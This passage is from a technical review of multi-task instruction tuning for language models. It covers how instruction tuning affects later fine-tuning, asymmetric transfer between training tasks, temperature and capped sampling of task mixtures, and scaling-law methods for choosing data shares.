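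- Few-shot fine-tuning: the researchers train a new LoRA for the task on up to 40 examples, then test it on 100 others.

Instruction tuning greatly improved in-context learning, but it made the model harder to fine-tune. The pretrained T5 adapted faster and reached higher scores than the instruction-tuned one, even when the instruction-tuned model's fine-tuning inputs included solved examples, as they had during instruction tuning.

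Despite this trade-off, the same held-out tasks tended to be hard on both tests. Across tasks, the instruction-tuned model's loss after fine-tuning on five examples had a rank correlation of 0.936 with its in-context loss. The fine-tuning inputs contained no solved examples, so in-context learning could not have directly caused this correlation. Mueller and colleagues take it as a sign that in-context learning depends partly on how close the model's parameters are to a good solution for the task.

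A simpler explanation is that some tasks are harder than others in any setting. There are many good ways to word a title, so its loss will be high however the model adapts, while a yes-or-no answer has a much lower loss. Correlations between *changes* in the two losses are more informative because they remove each task's fixed difficulty. When the researchers compared a model trained on at most 5,000 examples per task with one trained on at most 50, the changes still had a strong correlation of 0.705, although tasks with high losses also have more room to change.

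### Fewer examples, but not earlier stopping

Mueller and colleagues varied the limit on examples per task from 10 to 5,000. Both fine-tuning and in-context scores improved as the limit fell. With a limit of 10, the model trained on 6,190 examples, compared with about 1.5 million with a limit of 5,000. This supports the finding in *Super-NaturalInstructions* that a few dozen examples per task are enough.

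However, at 10 examples per task, every task has an equal share of the mixture. If the researchers kept to three passes through the data, the smallest run also had fewer than 1,200 steps. The improvement could therefore come partly from a different balance of tasks or shorter training.

Stopping a full-data run early did not have the same benefit. The researchers tested the model every 50,000 steps. In the first 50,000, in-context scores rose sharply and fine-tuning scores fell. After that, both rose until the end of training. The correlation between changes in the two scores was 0.245 in the first period and 0.621 in the rest. Most of the damage to fine-tuning occurred early, and further training repaired some of it. The same dip and recovery appeared in a model trained without solved examples or instructions, so learning to use prompts was not the cause. The first checkpoint came too late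 to show what happened during the first thousand or so steps, when the smallest-data model may have finished training.

They also compared ways of sampling the tasks. Sampling each task in proportion to its size gave the lowest loss both on new examples of the training tasks and on held-out tasks. Sampling all tasks equally made the model overfit the small ones, while starting with proportional sampling and gradually moving toward equal sampling made it underfit them. With the set of tasks fixed, the models that did best on their training tasks also did best on unseen ones, but four sampling schemes are too few to establish a general rule.

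### Why other studies find easier fine-tuning

*Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* (2023), which also tests models on tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, reports that instruction-tuned models need less data to learn a new task. In its single-task experiments, they surpassed earlier supervised results after training on a quarter of the target task's training data.

FLAN's researchers found the same direction of effect with soft prompts. They trained a separate prompt for each SuperGLUE task, using models that had seen nothing from that task's group during instruction tuning. The table gives averages of the eight published scores:

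| Examples for prompt tuning | Pretrained model | FLAN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 63.8 | 78.1 | +14.2 |
| Full training set | 79.2 | 87.4 | +8.2 |

Several differences in design could explain why Mueller and colleagues found the reverse:

- Their fine-tuning was extremely short. With batches of 32 and five passes through the data, five examples gave five updates and 40 gave ten. A model could be slow to change in its first ten updates and still learn well from a few hundred examples, which is probably closer to the amounts in *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*.
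- They used one learning rate for both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned model. Aribandi and colleagues found that ExT5 generally did better with a smaller rate than ordinary T5, typically 0.0001 instead of 0.001. The same could be true of other models trained on many tasks, although ExT5 used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA.
- FLAN's soft prompts contained only ten trainable vectors. They can bring out a skill the model already has, but they have less room than LoRA to teach a new one. Instruction tuning should help most when the skill is already there.
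- FLAN has more than a hundred times as many parameters as T5-Large, and its researchers saw instruction tuning hurt zero-shot performance in their smaller models.

The studies also use different baselines. A model that beats an earlier supervised result with less data learns the new task efficiently, but the gain comes from instruction tuning only if the pretrained model would have needed more data under the same conditions. Mueller and colleagues and the FLAN researchers both compared directly against the pretrained model, so their disagreement matters more. No experiment has yet varied model size, learning rate and fine-tuning method together to resolve it.

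*CLASS-IT* (2025) found a third pattern in small decoder-only models trained on roughly as much language as a child might encounter. Instruction tuning helped somewhat when the models were then fine-tuned further, but the benefit was less apparent in zero-shot tests. Those tests measured knowledge of grammar and facts rather than conversation, so a better ability to follow instructions could not have helped much. The result is weak evidence about larger models.

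Few recent studies appear to vary the number of training tasks on current models. Many new studies address a narrower question. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (2025), for example, trains Llama 3.1 and other models on three of four clinical datasets and tests them on the fourth, which measures transfer to new medical records on tasks already seen in training. Developers today also often start from a model already instruction-tuned on a large collection of tasks. Adding 500 tasks to such a model may have much less effect than it had on T5, which could barely follow a prompt before that training.

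### Mixing in pretraining text

If fine-tuning damages general abilities, continuing to train on ordinary text may help preserve them. Mueller and colleagues added one step on C4, the collection of web pages used to pretrain T5, after every three steps of instruction tuning. The model lost much less of its ability to adapt through fine-tuning, and its in-context learning on held-out tasks also improved. C4 contains no task instructions, and T5 had already trained on it, so the gain probably came from preserving or recovering abilities. However, the mixed run had a third more steps in total, because the number of instruction-tuning steps stayed the same.

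Iyer and colleagues tried several amounts of pretraining text in OPT-IML. Five-shot scores on held-out tasks improved with up to 10% but were worse at 50%, the next amount they tried. They settled on 5%. Mueller and colleagues' 25% falls between 10% and 50%, so both groups found that some pretraining text helps, but they don't agree on how much.

ExT5 used far more pretraining data, with two examples of C4 for every supervised example in its base model and four in the larger models. Without any C4, downstream performance was much worse. Mixing the supervised tasks into pretraining gave a SuperGLUE score of 79.9, compared with 78.1 for adding them in a separate stage afterward, even though the separate stage increased the total amount of training. ExT5's proportions of C4 are not directly comparable with those for instruction tuning, because ExT5 was learning its general knowledge of language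 from C4 for the first time.

The best amount of pretraining text may also depend on the kind of answer a developer needs. In OPT-IML, more of it improved ROUGE-L scores on written answers but lowered accuracy on tasks with a fixed set of options.

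## Which tasks help or hurt which others?

Adding training tasks can produce an average gain even when one of them does harm. To find such tasks, Siboni and Rostami estimated the effect of each training task on each held-out task.

Comparisons between tasks are often also comparisons between datasets with different subjects and styles. Siboni and Rostami reduced this problem by having GPT-5-mini write all the questions and answers from one collection of 110 papers on motor control and its disorders. They used the 88 oldest papers for training and the 22 newest for testing. The eight tasks are:

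- definitions of terms
- filling in a blank
- matching terms with definitions
- multiple-choice questions with one right answer
- multiple-choice questions with several right answers
- explanations of causes
- critiques of a study's methods
- multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence

The study used 751 LoRA runs on Mistral-24B and five sizes of Qwen3. It focused on causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques, on which the two largest models scored below 22% before fine-tuning. Every run left out the task being tested and used 6,000 training examples, split equally among the tasks in the mixture, so a two-task mixture had 3,000 examples of each task and a six-task mixture had 1,000.

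### The transfer map

For a held-out task $T$ and a mixture $M$, the researchers fitted an additive model of accuracy:

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S} \beta_{S\to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon$$

Here $z_S$ is 1 if the mixture includes task $S$ and 0 otherwise, $\mu_T$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The coefficient $\beta_{S\to T}$ is the change in accuracy from adding $S$ while keeping the total number of examples fixed, so it includes the accuracy lost by displacing examples of other tasks.

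A centered effect is this coefficient minus the average coefficient for the same held-out task. It estimates how many points the score changes when $S$ replaces an average task. The transfer map is the full table of centered effects. This part of it shows multi-hop questions on Qwen3-32B:

| Other task | Its effect on multi-hop questions | Effect of multi-hop questions on it |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
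| Causal explanations | +2.55 | +10.71 |
| Filling in a blank | +1.27 | +0.50 |
| Matching terms | +0.75 | +0.07 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | −0.03 | +0.29 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.09 | +0.69 |
| Critiques | −9.72 | −3.85 |

Training on definitions improves performance on multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions hurts performance on definitions. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero. The uncentered coefficient for the harmful effect is also negative, at −1.92, so the harm does not depend on using an average task as the baseline.

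On Qwen3-32B, the effect of one task on another differed reliably from the reverse effect in 14 of the 28 pairs of tasks, whereas chance would produce one or two such differences. In three pairs, or four on Mistral-24B, one task reliably helped the other but was reliably hurt by it. The largest difference was between causal explanations and multi-hop questions, which helped each other by very different amounts.

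Critiques did the most damage of any task, lowering multi-hop accuracy by 9.72 points on Qwen3-32B and 9.55 on Mistral-24B. The cause is unknown. Answer length is unlikely to explain it, because definitions and critiques both have reference answers of more than 30 words, and length barely correlated with the effects in the map.

### A worked prediction

The centered effects are enough to compare two mixtures with the same number of tasks. For example, replacing critiques with definitions is predicted to raise multi-hop accuracy on Qwen3-32B by 5.27 − (−9.72) = 14.99 points, whatever other tasks are in the mixture.

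Comparing mixtures of different sizes also requires the average coefficient, which is −0.17 for multi-hop questions. Adding it to the centered effects recovers the original coefficients. Siboni and Rostami keep every task whose original coefficient is positive. For multi-hop questions, this leaves definitions, causal explanations, filling in blanks and matching terms. The predicted gain over training on all seven tasks is the sum of the dropped coefficients with the sign reversed:

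$$-\big[(-9.72-0.17)+(-0.09-0.17)+(-0.03-0.17)\big] = 10.35$$

Dropping critiques accounts for 9.89 of these points. The prediction the researchers recorded before training was slightly lower than this total, at 9.92 points, because its fit counted repeated runs separately. The actual gain, averaged over three runs, was 11.89 points. Accuracy was about 20% before fine-tuning, 22% after training on all seven tasks and 34% after training on the four selected ones.

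Scores on multi-hop questions fell from 32.1% to 22.0% when critiques were added to a mixture of the six other tasks. Each of those six tasks lost only a seventh of its examples to make room for critiques, so the lost examples are unlikely to explain a ten-point drop.

### Why the number of tasks has no separate effect

Suppose a researcher wants to measure the effect of the number of tasks, $d$, separately from the effects of the tasks themselves. The natural approach is to add a term $\gamma d$ to the model. But the number of tasks is just the sum of the indicators, $d = \sum_S z_S$. If every task's coefficient rises by some number $c$ and $\gamma$ falls by $c$, the prediction for a mixture of $d$ tasks changes by

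$$c\sum_S z_S - c\,d = c\,d - c\,d = 0$$

Every prediction stays the same, so no amount of data can determine $\gamma$. If each task can have its own effect, "more tasks help" and "the average task helps" are the same claim.

Scores can rise with the number of tasks even if one of them is harmful. Suppose three tasks change the score by 6, 3 and −3 points. They add 2 points on average, but the best mixture leaves out the third. The gains that FLAN and Tk-Instruct got from broader mixtures are therefore evidence that added tasks help on average, but not that every task helps.

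In the Qwen3-32B experiments, the choice of tasks in an unseen mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on a given held-out task, while the number of tasks explained 11%. On Mistral-24B, the figures were 75% and 0.3%. Allowing pairs of tasks to interact raised the share explained by the choice of tasks to about 84% on both models, so the tasks' effects are not purely additive.

The order in which developers add tasks matters for the same reason. Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *TaskWeb*, ranked training tasks by their expected benefit for each of 11 held-out tasks, using at most 32 examples of the held-out task. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on the highest-ranked ones:

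| Number of training tasks | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average held-out accuracy | 54.28 | 59.03 | 60.69 | 59.36 | 58.16 |

Training on five tasks scored 2.5 points higher than training on 21, although the larger mixture had about four times as many examples. More than half of that lead comes from one test of pronoun resolution, and without it the lead is 1.3 points. Choosing the wrong tasks had a larger effect, since training on the five lowest-ranked tasks gave an average score of about 47%. *SMART* (2024), which builds mixtures from representative tasks, also reports that performance peaked after a few tasks and did not stay there as more were added.

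### Predictions recorded before training

Siboni and Rostami tested their map on three held-out tasks in each of three settings, including Qwen3-32B trained on a second corpus, 951 abstracts about cancer immunotherapy. In one of the nine cases the rule kept all seven tasks, so there was nothing to compare. The table shows the other eight, as gains in percentage points over training on all seven tasks:

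| Model and corpus | Held-out task | Tasks kept | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, motor control | Causal explanations | 4 | +2.64 | −0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B, motor control | Multi-hop questions | 4 | +9.92 | +11.89 |
| Qwen3-32B, motor control | Critiques | 4 | +3.53 | +7.96 |
| Mistral-24B, motor control | Causal explanations | 5 | +3.79 | +2.49 |
| Mistral-24B, motor control | Multi-hop questions | 3 | +14.86 | +13.76 |
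| Mistral-24B, motor control | Critiques | 6 | +4.95 | +8.56 |
| Qwen3-32B, immunotherapy | Causal explanations | 3 | +1.18 | −0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B, immunotherapy | Multi-hop questions | 5 | +2.68 | +3.10 |

The predictions were off by 2.31 points on average. Predicting no change would have given an average error of 6.20, and predicting the same number every time would have given 4.80, with the best number chosen after seeing the results. The two predictions with the wrong sign were for small effects, and neither actual loss was distinguishable from zero.

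The map changed little between models. The 32B map correlated at 0.76 to 0.92 with the maps of the four smaller Qwen3 models and at 0.88 with Mistral-24B's. Mixtures chosen with the 32B map beat training on all seven tasks in 11 of 12 tests on the smaller models, by an average of 4.44 points. Mixtures chosen with each model's own map gained an average of 6.53 points.

Developers would usually want the reverse, using a small model to choose a large model's data. The similarity of the maps suggests that this could work, but the recorded tests only used a large model to choose data for smaller ones. On Qwen3-32B, a reduced set of 24 runs was enough to get 96% of the gain from the full set. A set of that size took about 22 GPU-hours at 32 billion parameters and 11 to 16 at the smaller sizes, so using a small model might save only a modest amount of compute.

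Agreement with the second corpus, on immunotherapy, was much weaker. Its map had a correlation of 0.55 with the Qwen3-32B map for motor control and 0.28 with the Mistral-24B map. This may partly be noise, because the immunotherapy test had only a tenth as many questions. The documents were also shorter and the training sets smaller, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the subject. Critiques were still the most harmful task for multi-hop questions.

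### Could something else explain the gains?

Scoring was automatic. For tasks with written answers, a program accepted an answer if its cosine similarity to GPT-5-mini's reference exceeded 0.85. The program compared both the whole answers and their individual sentences, and an answer needed to pass only one comparison. The two comparisons are identical when the answer and the reference are each one sentence long, so the second can help only when at least one of them is longer.

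The choice of mixture sometimes changed the length of answers drastically. Mistral-24B wrote more than one sentence in 94.4% of its critiques after training on all seven tasks, but in only 0.2% after training on the selected six. Among single-sentence answers, the 8.56-point gain on critiques disappeared, although one of the two models wrote very few such answers. The large multi-hop gains held up better, at 11.44 points on Qwen3-32B and 13.22 on Mistral-24B, but Mistral's gain shrinks to 4.79 points under the sentence-by-sentence comparison alone.

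Smaller mixtures also contain more examples of each task. The selected mixtures had 1.2 to 2.3 times as many examples per task as the seven-task mixture, and no run controlled for this difference. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on more examples of the useful tasks rather than from leaving out harmful ones.

The mixtures selected for one task scored an average of 2.4 points lower than the seven-task mixture on six other tasks. This drop may be acceptable for a specialist model, but a general assistant would need a mixture chosen for several tasks at once.

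The additive model ignores the order of training, which can matter. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on definitions and critiques in separate blocks, its multi-hop accuracy was 9.55 points higher with definitions last than with critiques last. They had predicted that putting the more helpful task last would always work better, but it did for only one of the five pairs of training tasks.

### Why similarity is not enough

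A similarity score doesn't show whether training on one task will help or hurt another, although training on tasks that resemble the target is a common shortcut. Two tasks may depend on the same parts of a network but need opposite changes to them. The score is also usually the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a pair in which A helps B and B hurts A.

A measure from Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning*, makes this easy to see. They train a LoRA update $B_iA_i$ for each task and compare the directions in which the updates can change a layer's output:

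$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,\lVert U_i^\top U_j\rVert_F$$

The columns of $U_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the column space of $B_iA_i$, $r$ is the rank, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose the update for task $j$ is the opposite of the update for task $i$, so $B_jA_j = -B_iA_i$. Its columns span the same space, so $U_j$ can equal $U_i$. Then $U_i^\top U_j$ is the identity matrix, its norm is $\sqrt r$, and the similarity is 1, the highest possible value, even though the two updates would cancel if added.

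High similarity therefore shows that tasks could affect each other strongly, but not whether they would help or hurt each other. This may be why studies of overlap reach opposite conclusions. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* associates more overlap with greater damage. Magakyan and colleagues found that a model got better at removing even numbers from lists when it trained alongside more similar tasks. However, their model also trained on the target task and had a small separate set of parameters for each task, which could reduce some of the interference.

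Siboni and Rostami compared their map with a selector that used the similarity between questions and answers. In the motor-control experiments, the similarity selector's mixtures scored 3.11 to 9.68 points lower than the map's on multi-hop questions and critiques when both had the same number of tasks. For Qwen3-32B on multi-hop questions, adding critiques as the fifth task widened the gap from 3.11 to 12.90 points. The two methods did about equally well on causal explanations. Each comparison used one run per mixture.

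A simpler method that also uses measured effects came within 2.73 points of the map in all six motor-control comparisons. It trained a model on each task alone, ranked the tasks by the resulting score on the target, and combined the best ones. Training on only the single best task beat the map's mixture in three of the six comparisons, but performance on the other tasks suffered. The advantage over choosing tasks by similarity therefore seems to come mainly from measuring transfer, and less from the additive model.

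Measuring transfer with gradients takes less compute and still shows whether the effect is positive or negative. *LESS* (2024) uses gradients to estimate how much each training example would lower the loss on a handful of target examples. Like any gradient-based estimate, this is more accurate for small training steps than for whole training runs.

### Asymmetry in other studies

Earlier work also found that transfer depends on direction. Kim and colleagues ran about 25,000 experiments on 22 tasks, fine-tuning a model on one task and then on 1,000 examples of another. The effects had the same sign in both directions for only 97 of 210 pairs, so whether A helped B did not predict whether B helped A. But many effects were probably close to zero, and noise can easily change the sign of a small effect.

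Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time. Training on code nearly doubled the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems, from 9.78% to 19.18%. Training on math lowered its coding score from 21.55% to 20.50%, a drop small enough that it may not be a real effect.

Their results also show why a shared label such as "sentiment classification" is a poor guide to whether training on one task will help another. The original model classified 63.55% of Flipkart product reviews correctly. Training on IMDB film reviews raised this to 85.55%, while training on Amazon product reviews lowered it to 39.95%. About 81% of the Flipkart reviews are positive, so much of the gain could come from answering "positive" more often. The Amazon data use five star ratings instead of Flipkart's three classes, so the loss could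 come from the difference in answer format.

Even the balance of labels within one dataset affects transfer. When Krishna and colleagues raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data to 50%, the model's accuracy on IMDB fell from 77.15% to 57.80%. *DataProphet* (2026) similarly reports that, for models that take images and text, transfer across 14 datasets depended on the specific dataset rather than the broader type of task.

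Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, tested nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on four multiple-choice benchmarks in 11 languages. They trained on one benchmark in one language at a time, with at most 270 examples. These are the average changes on the other benchmarks in the same language, in percentage points:

| Tested on | After ARC-Challenge | After HellaSwag | After TruthfulQA | After Global-MMLU |
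|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | +3.09 | +2.55 | +2.71 | – |
| HellaSwag | +0.24 | – | +1.24 | +0.09 |
| ARC-Challenge | – | +0.36 | −0.43 | +0.14 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.01 | −0.15 | – | −0.14 |

Fine-tuning on each of the other benchmarks improved performance on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. Fine-tuning on Global-MMLU barely improved performance on the others, though it had the fewest training examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as a fragile recipient, but its average losses from fine-tuning on other benchmarks were at most 0.15 points.

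In these cross-benchmark tests, the benchmark being tested explained 49% of the variation and the training benchmark only 2%. This is consistent with Siboni and Rostami's results, because they removed differences between held-out tasks before comparing training tasks. The two studies differ on how well results carry over between models. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' study, rankings of which benchmarks gained most from a given training benchmark were barely similar across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.11. The effects in that study were mostly small, so noise could easily change a ranking, but only a great deal of noise could hide a ten-point loss from critiques.

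### Same task, different subject

A model may transfer what it learns more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of task. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found a similar pattern with languages. Training on the same benchmark in another language raised scores by 1.25 points on average, while training on a different benchmark in the same language raised them by 0.81. Scores fell by at least one point in 7.1% of cases when the language changed and in 11.4% when the benchmark changed.

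In *WOVEN* (2026), a study of image-and-text models, training sets that taught the same type of reasoning tended to help the same benchmarks. Sets that shared only a type of action were no more similar in which benchmarks they helped than sets that shared neither.

Harmful behavior appears to spread in a similar way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, wrote harmful answers for four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) in medicine, finance and sports. They fine-tuned models on one combination of task and subject and tested them on all 12 combinations. Harmful behavior spread more strongly to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject. It also spread readily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. A safety test that varies only the subject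 could therefore miss differences between tasks.

Some of the variation between tasks may arise because some leave less room for harm: a summary offers fewer opportunities for dangerous recommendations than an open question about money. But Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial language in which they controlled how similar the tasks and subjects were. The choice of task mattered much less for repair, since further training on harmless answers from almost any of the 12 combinations brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero.

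## How should each task's share of the data be set?

Siboni and Rostami split each training set equally among the chosen tasks. This is easy when every task has plenty of examples, but most mixtures combine datasets of very different sizes, so a developer has to decide how much to correct the imbalance.

### Four sampling rules

Let $n_k$ be the number of examples available for task $k$, $K$ the number of tasks, and $w_k$ the share of task $k$ in what the model sees. Four rules are common:

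- Equal: $w_k = \dfrac{1}{K}$
- Size-proportional: $w_k = \dfrac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}$
- Capped: $w_k = \dfrac{\min(n_k, C)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, C)}$
- Temperature-scaled: $w_k = \dfrac{n_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j n_j^{1/T}}$

Under a cap of $C$, a dataset with more than $C$ examples gets the same share as one with exactly $C$. At a temperature of $T = 1$, each dataset's share is proportional to its size, and higher temperatures make the shares more equal. At $T = 2$, a dataset 100 times as large as another gets 10 times its share. Developers can also apply a cap and then a temperature.

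The table applies these rules to RTE, which has 2,490 examples, and English-French translation, which has 15.8 million. The last two columns show how many times the model would go through the RTE data in a run of 64,000 examples and in a run 100 times as long.

| Rule | RTE's share | Passes, short run | Passes, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-proportional | 0.016% | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Cap of 2^19 (524,288) | 0.47% | 0.12 | 12 |
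| Temperature 2, no cap | 1.2% | 0.32 | 32 |
| Cap of 2^19, temperature 2 | 6.4% | 1.7 | 166 |
| Equal | 50% | 13 | 1,285 |

Size-proportional sampling includes about ten RTE examples in the short run, too few to learn much from. Equal sampling repeats each RTE example 1,285 times in the long run but covers only a fifth of the French data. The model can then lower its RTE loss by memorizing the answers, which does not help with new questions, while it could still be learning from unseen translations. The best share also depends on the length of the run, because the cap alone gives RTE too few examples in the short run but a reasonable 12 passes in the long one.

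### T5's mixing experiments

The T5 researchers compared these rules on a model with 220 million parameters. Their multi-task runs trained a model from scratch on a mix of the supervised tasks and unlabeled text, rather than fine-tuning a pretrained one. Each run lasted 786,432 steps, as many as the baseline's pretraining and fine-tuning combined. The researchers could pick a different saved version of the model for each task, which favors the multi-task runs.

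| Training | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | English-French | English-Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then one task | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 39.82 | 27.65 |
| Equal | 76.13 | 63.37 | 76.51 | 34.31 | 26.78 |
| Cap of 2^16 | 80.45 | 69.95 | 77.25 | 34.99 | 27.10 |
| Cap of 2^19 | 81.42 | 67.30 | 79.78 | 36.30 | 27.76 |
| Cap of 2^21 | 79.83 | 65.10 | 79.50 | 37.22 | 27.13 |
| Cap of 2^21, temperature 2 | 81.90 | 69.92 | 79.42 | 36.72 | 27.20 |
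| Cap of 2^21, temperature 8 | 77.21 | 66.07 | 77.14 | 35.35 | 27.17 |

Equal sampling gave the worst score in every column. The unlabeled text counted as one of the tasks, so the model may have seen too little of it to learn general language skills. The result therefore does not show that equal shares are always bad.

The best cap differed between tasks. French kept improving as the cap rose, since a higher cap gave it a larger share, while SuperGLUE did best with the lowest cap. A temperature of 2 was a good compromise, raising the SuperGLUE score by 4.8 points and lowering the French score by only 0.5 compared with the same cap and no temperature. Even so, multi-task training generally did worse than fine-tuning a separate model for each task.

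That gap mostly disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the multi-task model on each task afterward. They also ran a leave-one-out test, in which they removed a task from the mixture and then fine-tuned the model on it. All the mixtures below used a cap of 2^19:

| Training | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | English-French | English-Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture only | 81.42 | 67.30 | 79.78 | 36.30 | 27.76 |
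| Mixture, then one task | 83.11 | 71.03 | 80.26 | 39.80 | 28.07 |
| Mixture without the task, then that task | 81.98 | 71.68 | 79.97 | 39.79 | 27.87 |
| Supervised tasks only, then one task | 79.93 | 65.36 | 77.38 | 40.13 | 28.04 |

Leaving a task out lowered its score by at most 1.1 points, and the SuperGLUE score rose slightly. Training on the other tasks had therefore not made the model much harder to adapt. But the model was trained on the omitted task for 262,144 steps before the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could have done the task from a prompt. Removing the unlabeled text lowered scores far more, except in translation.

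Fine-tuning on each task afterward makes the exact shares less important but produces a separate model for every task, so a developer who wants a single model still has to choose the shares.

### Interference in multilingual translation

The right balance also depends on the size of the model. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2023), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained translation models from scratch on English paired with up to 15 other languages. They compared the test loss on one language pair with that of a model trained on that pair alone:

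$$I = \frac{L_{\text{alone}} - L_{\text{mixed}}}{L_{\text{alone}}}$$

A negative value means that the other languages did harm. These are the results for English-Spanish when the researchers added 15.2 million English-French examples:

| Model parameters | With 118,000 Spanish examples | With 15.2 million Spanish examples |
|---|---|---|
| 11 million | +8% | −8% |
| 44 million | +31% | −4% |
| 176 million | +42% | +2% |

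French data helped a great deal when Spanish data were scarce. When Spanish data were plentiful, French data harmed the two smaller models and slightly helped the largest. In a further test, Spanish still had 15.2 million examples but made up only a fifth of the data. The two smaller models then suffered severe interference, the 176-million-parameter model had none, and a 704-million-parameter model clearly benefited from the other languages.

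The choice of added languages mattered much less. With the full Spanish dataset, replacing French with Chinese changed the result by no more than two percentage points at any size. Splitting the same amount of other data among 14 languages instead of one also had little effect.

Temperature controlled the balance between large and small languages. In the full dataset, Czech has 51.8 million examples and Gujarati has 156,000. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 lifts Gujarati's share from 0.08% to 3.5% and cuts Czech's from 27% to 11%. Earlier work usually used 5. In the two smaller models, higher temperatures mostly helped the small languages and hurt the large ones. The two larger models got worse at temperatures of 3 and above, and 1 or 2 was often better than 5 for both large and small languages. Poorly chosen temperatures may therefore explain some earlier reports of severe interference.

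A shortage of parameters is a less likely cause of the damage seen in fine-tuned language models. The mT5 model that almost lost its German after training on RTE and French had 13 billion parameters. German was also a held-out task, so no temperature could have given it a share of the training data. Shaham and colleagues, by contrast, tested only language pairs that were in the training data.

### Predicting the loss of a mixture

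Temperature is one setting for all tasks, and it takes only their sizes into account. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead predict how the loss on each kind of data, or domain, depends on the mixture. If $N_i$ of the $N$ training tokens come from domain $i$, the predicted loss on new examples from that domain is

$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i + k_i\,(N - N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

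$E_i$ is the loss that remains however much data the model gets, and $\beta_i$ controls how quickly the rest shrinks. The term with $k_i$ represents help from other domains by converting their tokens into an equivalent number of tokens from domain $i$. The method has four steps:

1. Train the model on a small mixture with equal amounts of each domain.
2. For each domain, repeat this four times with a third, half, twice and three times as much of its data, keeping the others fixed. Three domains require 13 runs in all.
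3. Fit the five constants for each domain to its five measured losses.
4. For the real budget, find the shares that minimize the sum of the predicted losses.

At the best mixture, moving a few tokens from one domain to another no longer lowers the total loss. Each domain's returns diminish, so the best mixture doesn't consist of a single domain. For Llama 3.2 3B and a budget of 20 million tokens, the published constants give shares of roughly 40% for instruction following, 35% for code and 25% for math.

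Transfer between domains has almost no effect on that calculation. With $N$ in tokens, as the paper defines it, the 12 million tokens of code and math count as about 1,100 tokens of instruction data. The estimate is also uncertain. The other domains' data stay fixed while a domain's own data vary, so the term $k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ is a constant in the fit. Many pairs of $k_i$ and $\alpha_i$ give the same constant but predict different amounts of transfer at larger budgets.

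The formula also has no good way to represent one domain's data hurting another. All three published values of $k_i$ are positive, so extra data from another domain can only lower the predicted loss, unless it replaces some of the domain's own data. The formula also treats all other domains as interchangeable, whereas Siboni and Rostami found that definitions helped multi-hop questions and critiques hurt them. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), a study of pretraining, gives each domain its own coefficient for each benchmark, and these coefficients can be negative. On nine instruction tasks, a formula tested in *Aioli* (2024), with a separate coefficient for each pair of tasks, explained 89% of the variation in loss on average.

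### Gains over simple baselines

Despite these simplifications, the chosen shares performed almost as well as the best mixture tested. Li and colleagues tried 21 mixtures of instructions, math and code on four models, with budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. Models trained on the shares their method chose had, on average, only 0.66% higher perplexity than those trained on the best of the 21.

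They then changed the shares in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, which they divided into six domains. The table gives the average score on six groups of benchmarks:

| Shares | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 50.1 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Equal numbers of tokens | 49.1 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| Equal numbers of examples | 47.7 | 60.2 | 68.5 |
| Optimized | 50.4 | 63.8 | 68.0 |

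The optimized shares beat the best simple rule by 0.3 and 0.2 points on the Llama models and trailed it by 0.5 on Qwen. Their main advantage is consistency, since no single simple rule did well on all three models. On the 70B model, they scored 2.7 points higher than the original shares, but only because of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the score rose from 44.5 to 68.3. Without HumanEval, the original shares are ahead by 1.5 points.

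The same model's score on IFEval, the test of following instructions, dropped from 65.3 to 51.2, although the optimized mixture contained more data for this skill. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had to repeat the available examples many times to fill the larger share, and the formula counts a repeated token as new. But the 70B model's perplexity on new examples from that domain improved from 2.17 to 2.06, which overfitting would not usually cause. Lower loss on the training domains may simply not predict benchmark scores reliably. Li and colleagues found no relation between the two on a second collection, Orca, where all the ways of setting the shares did about equally well.

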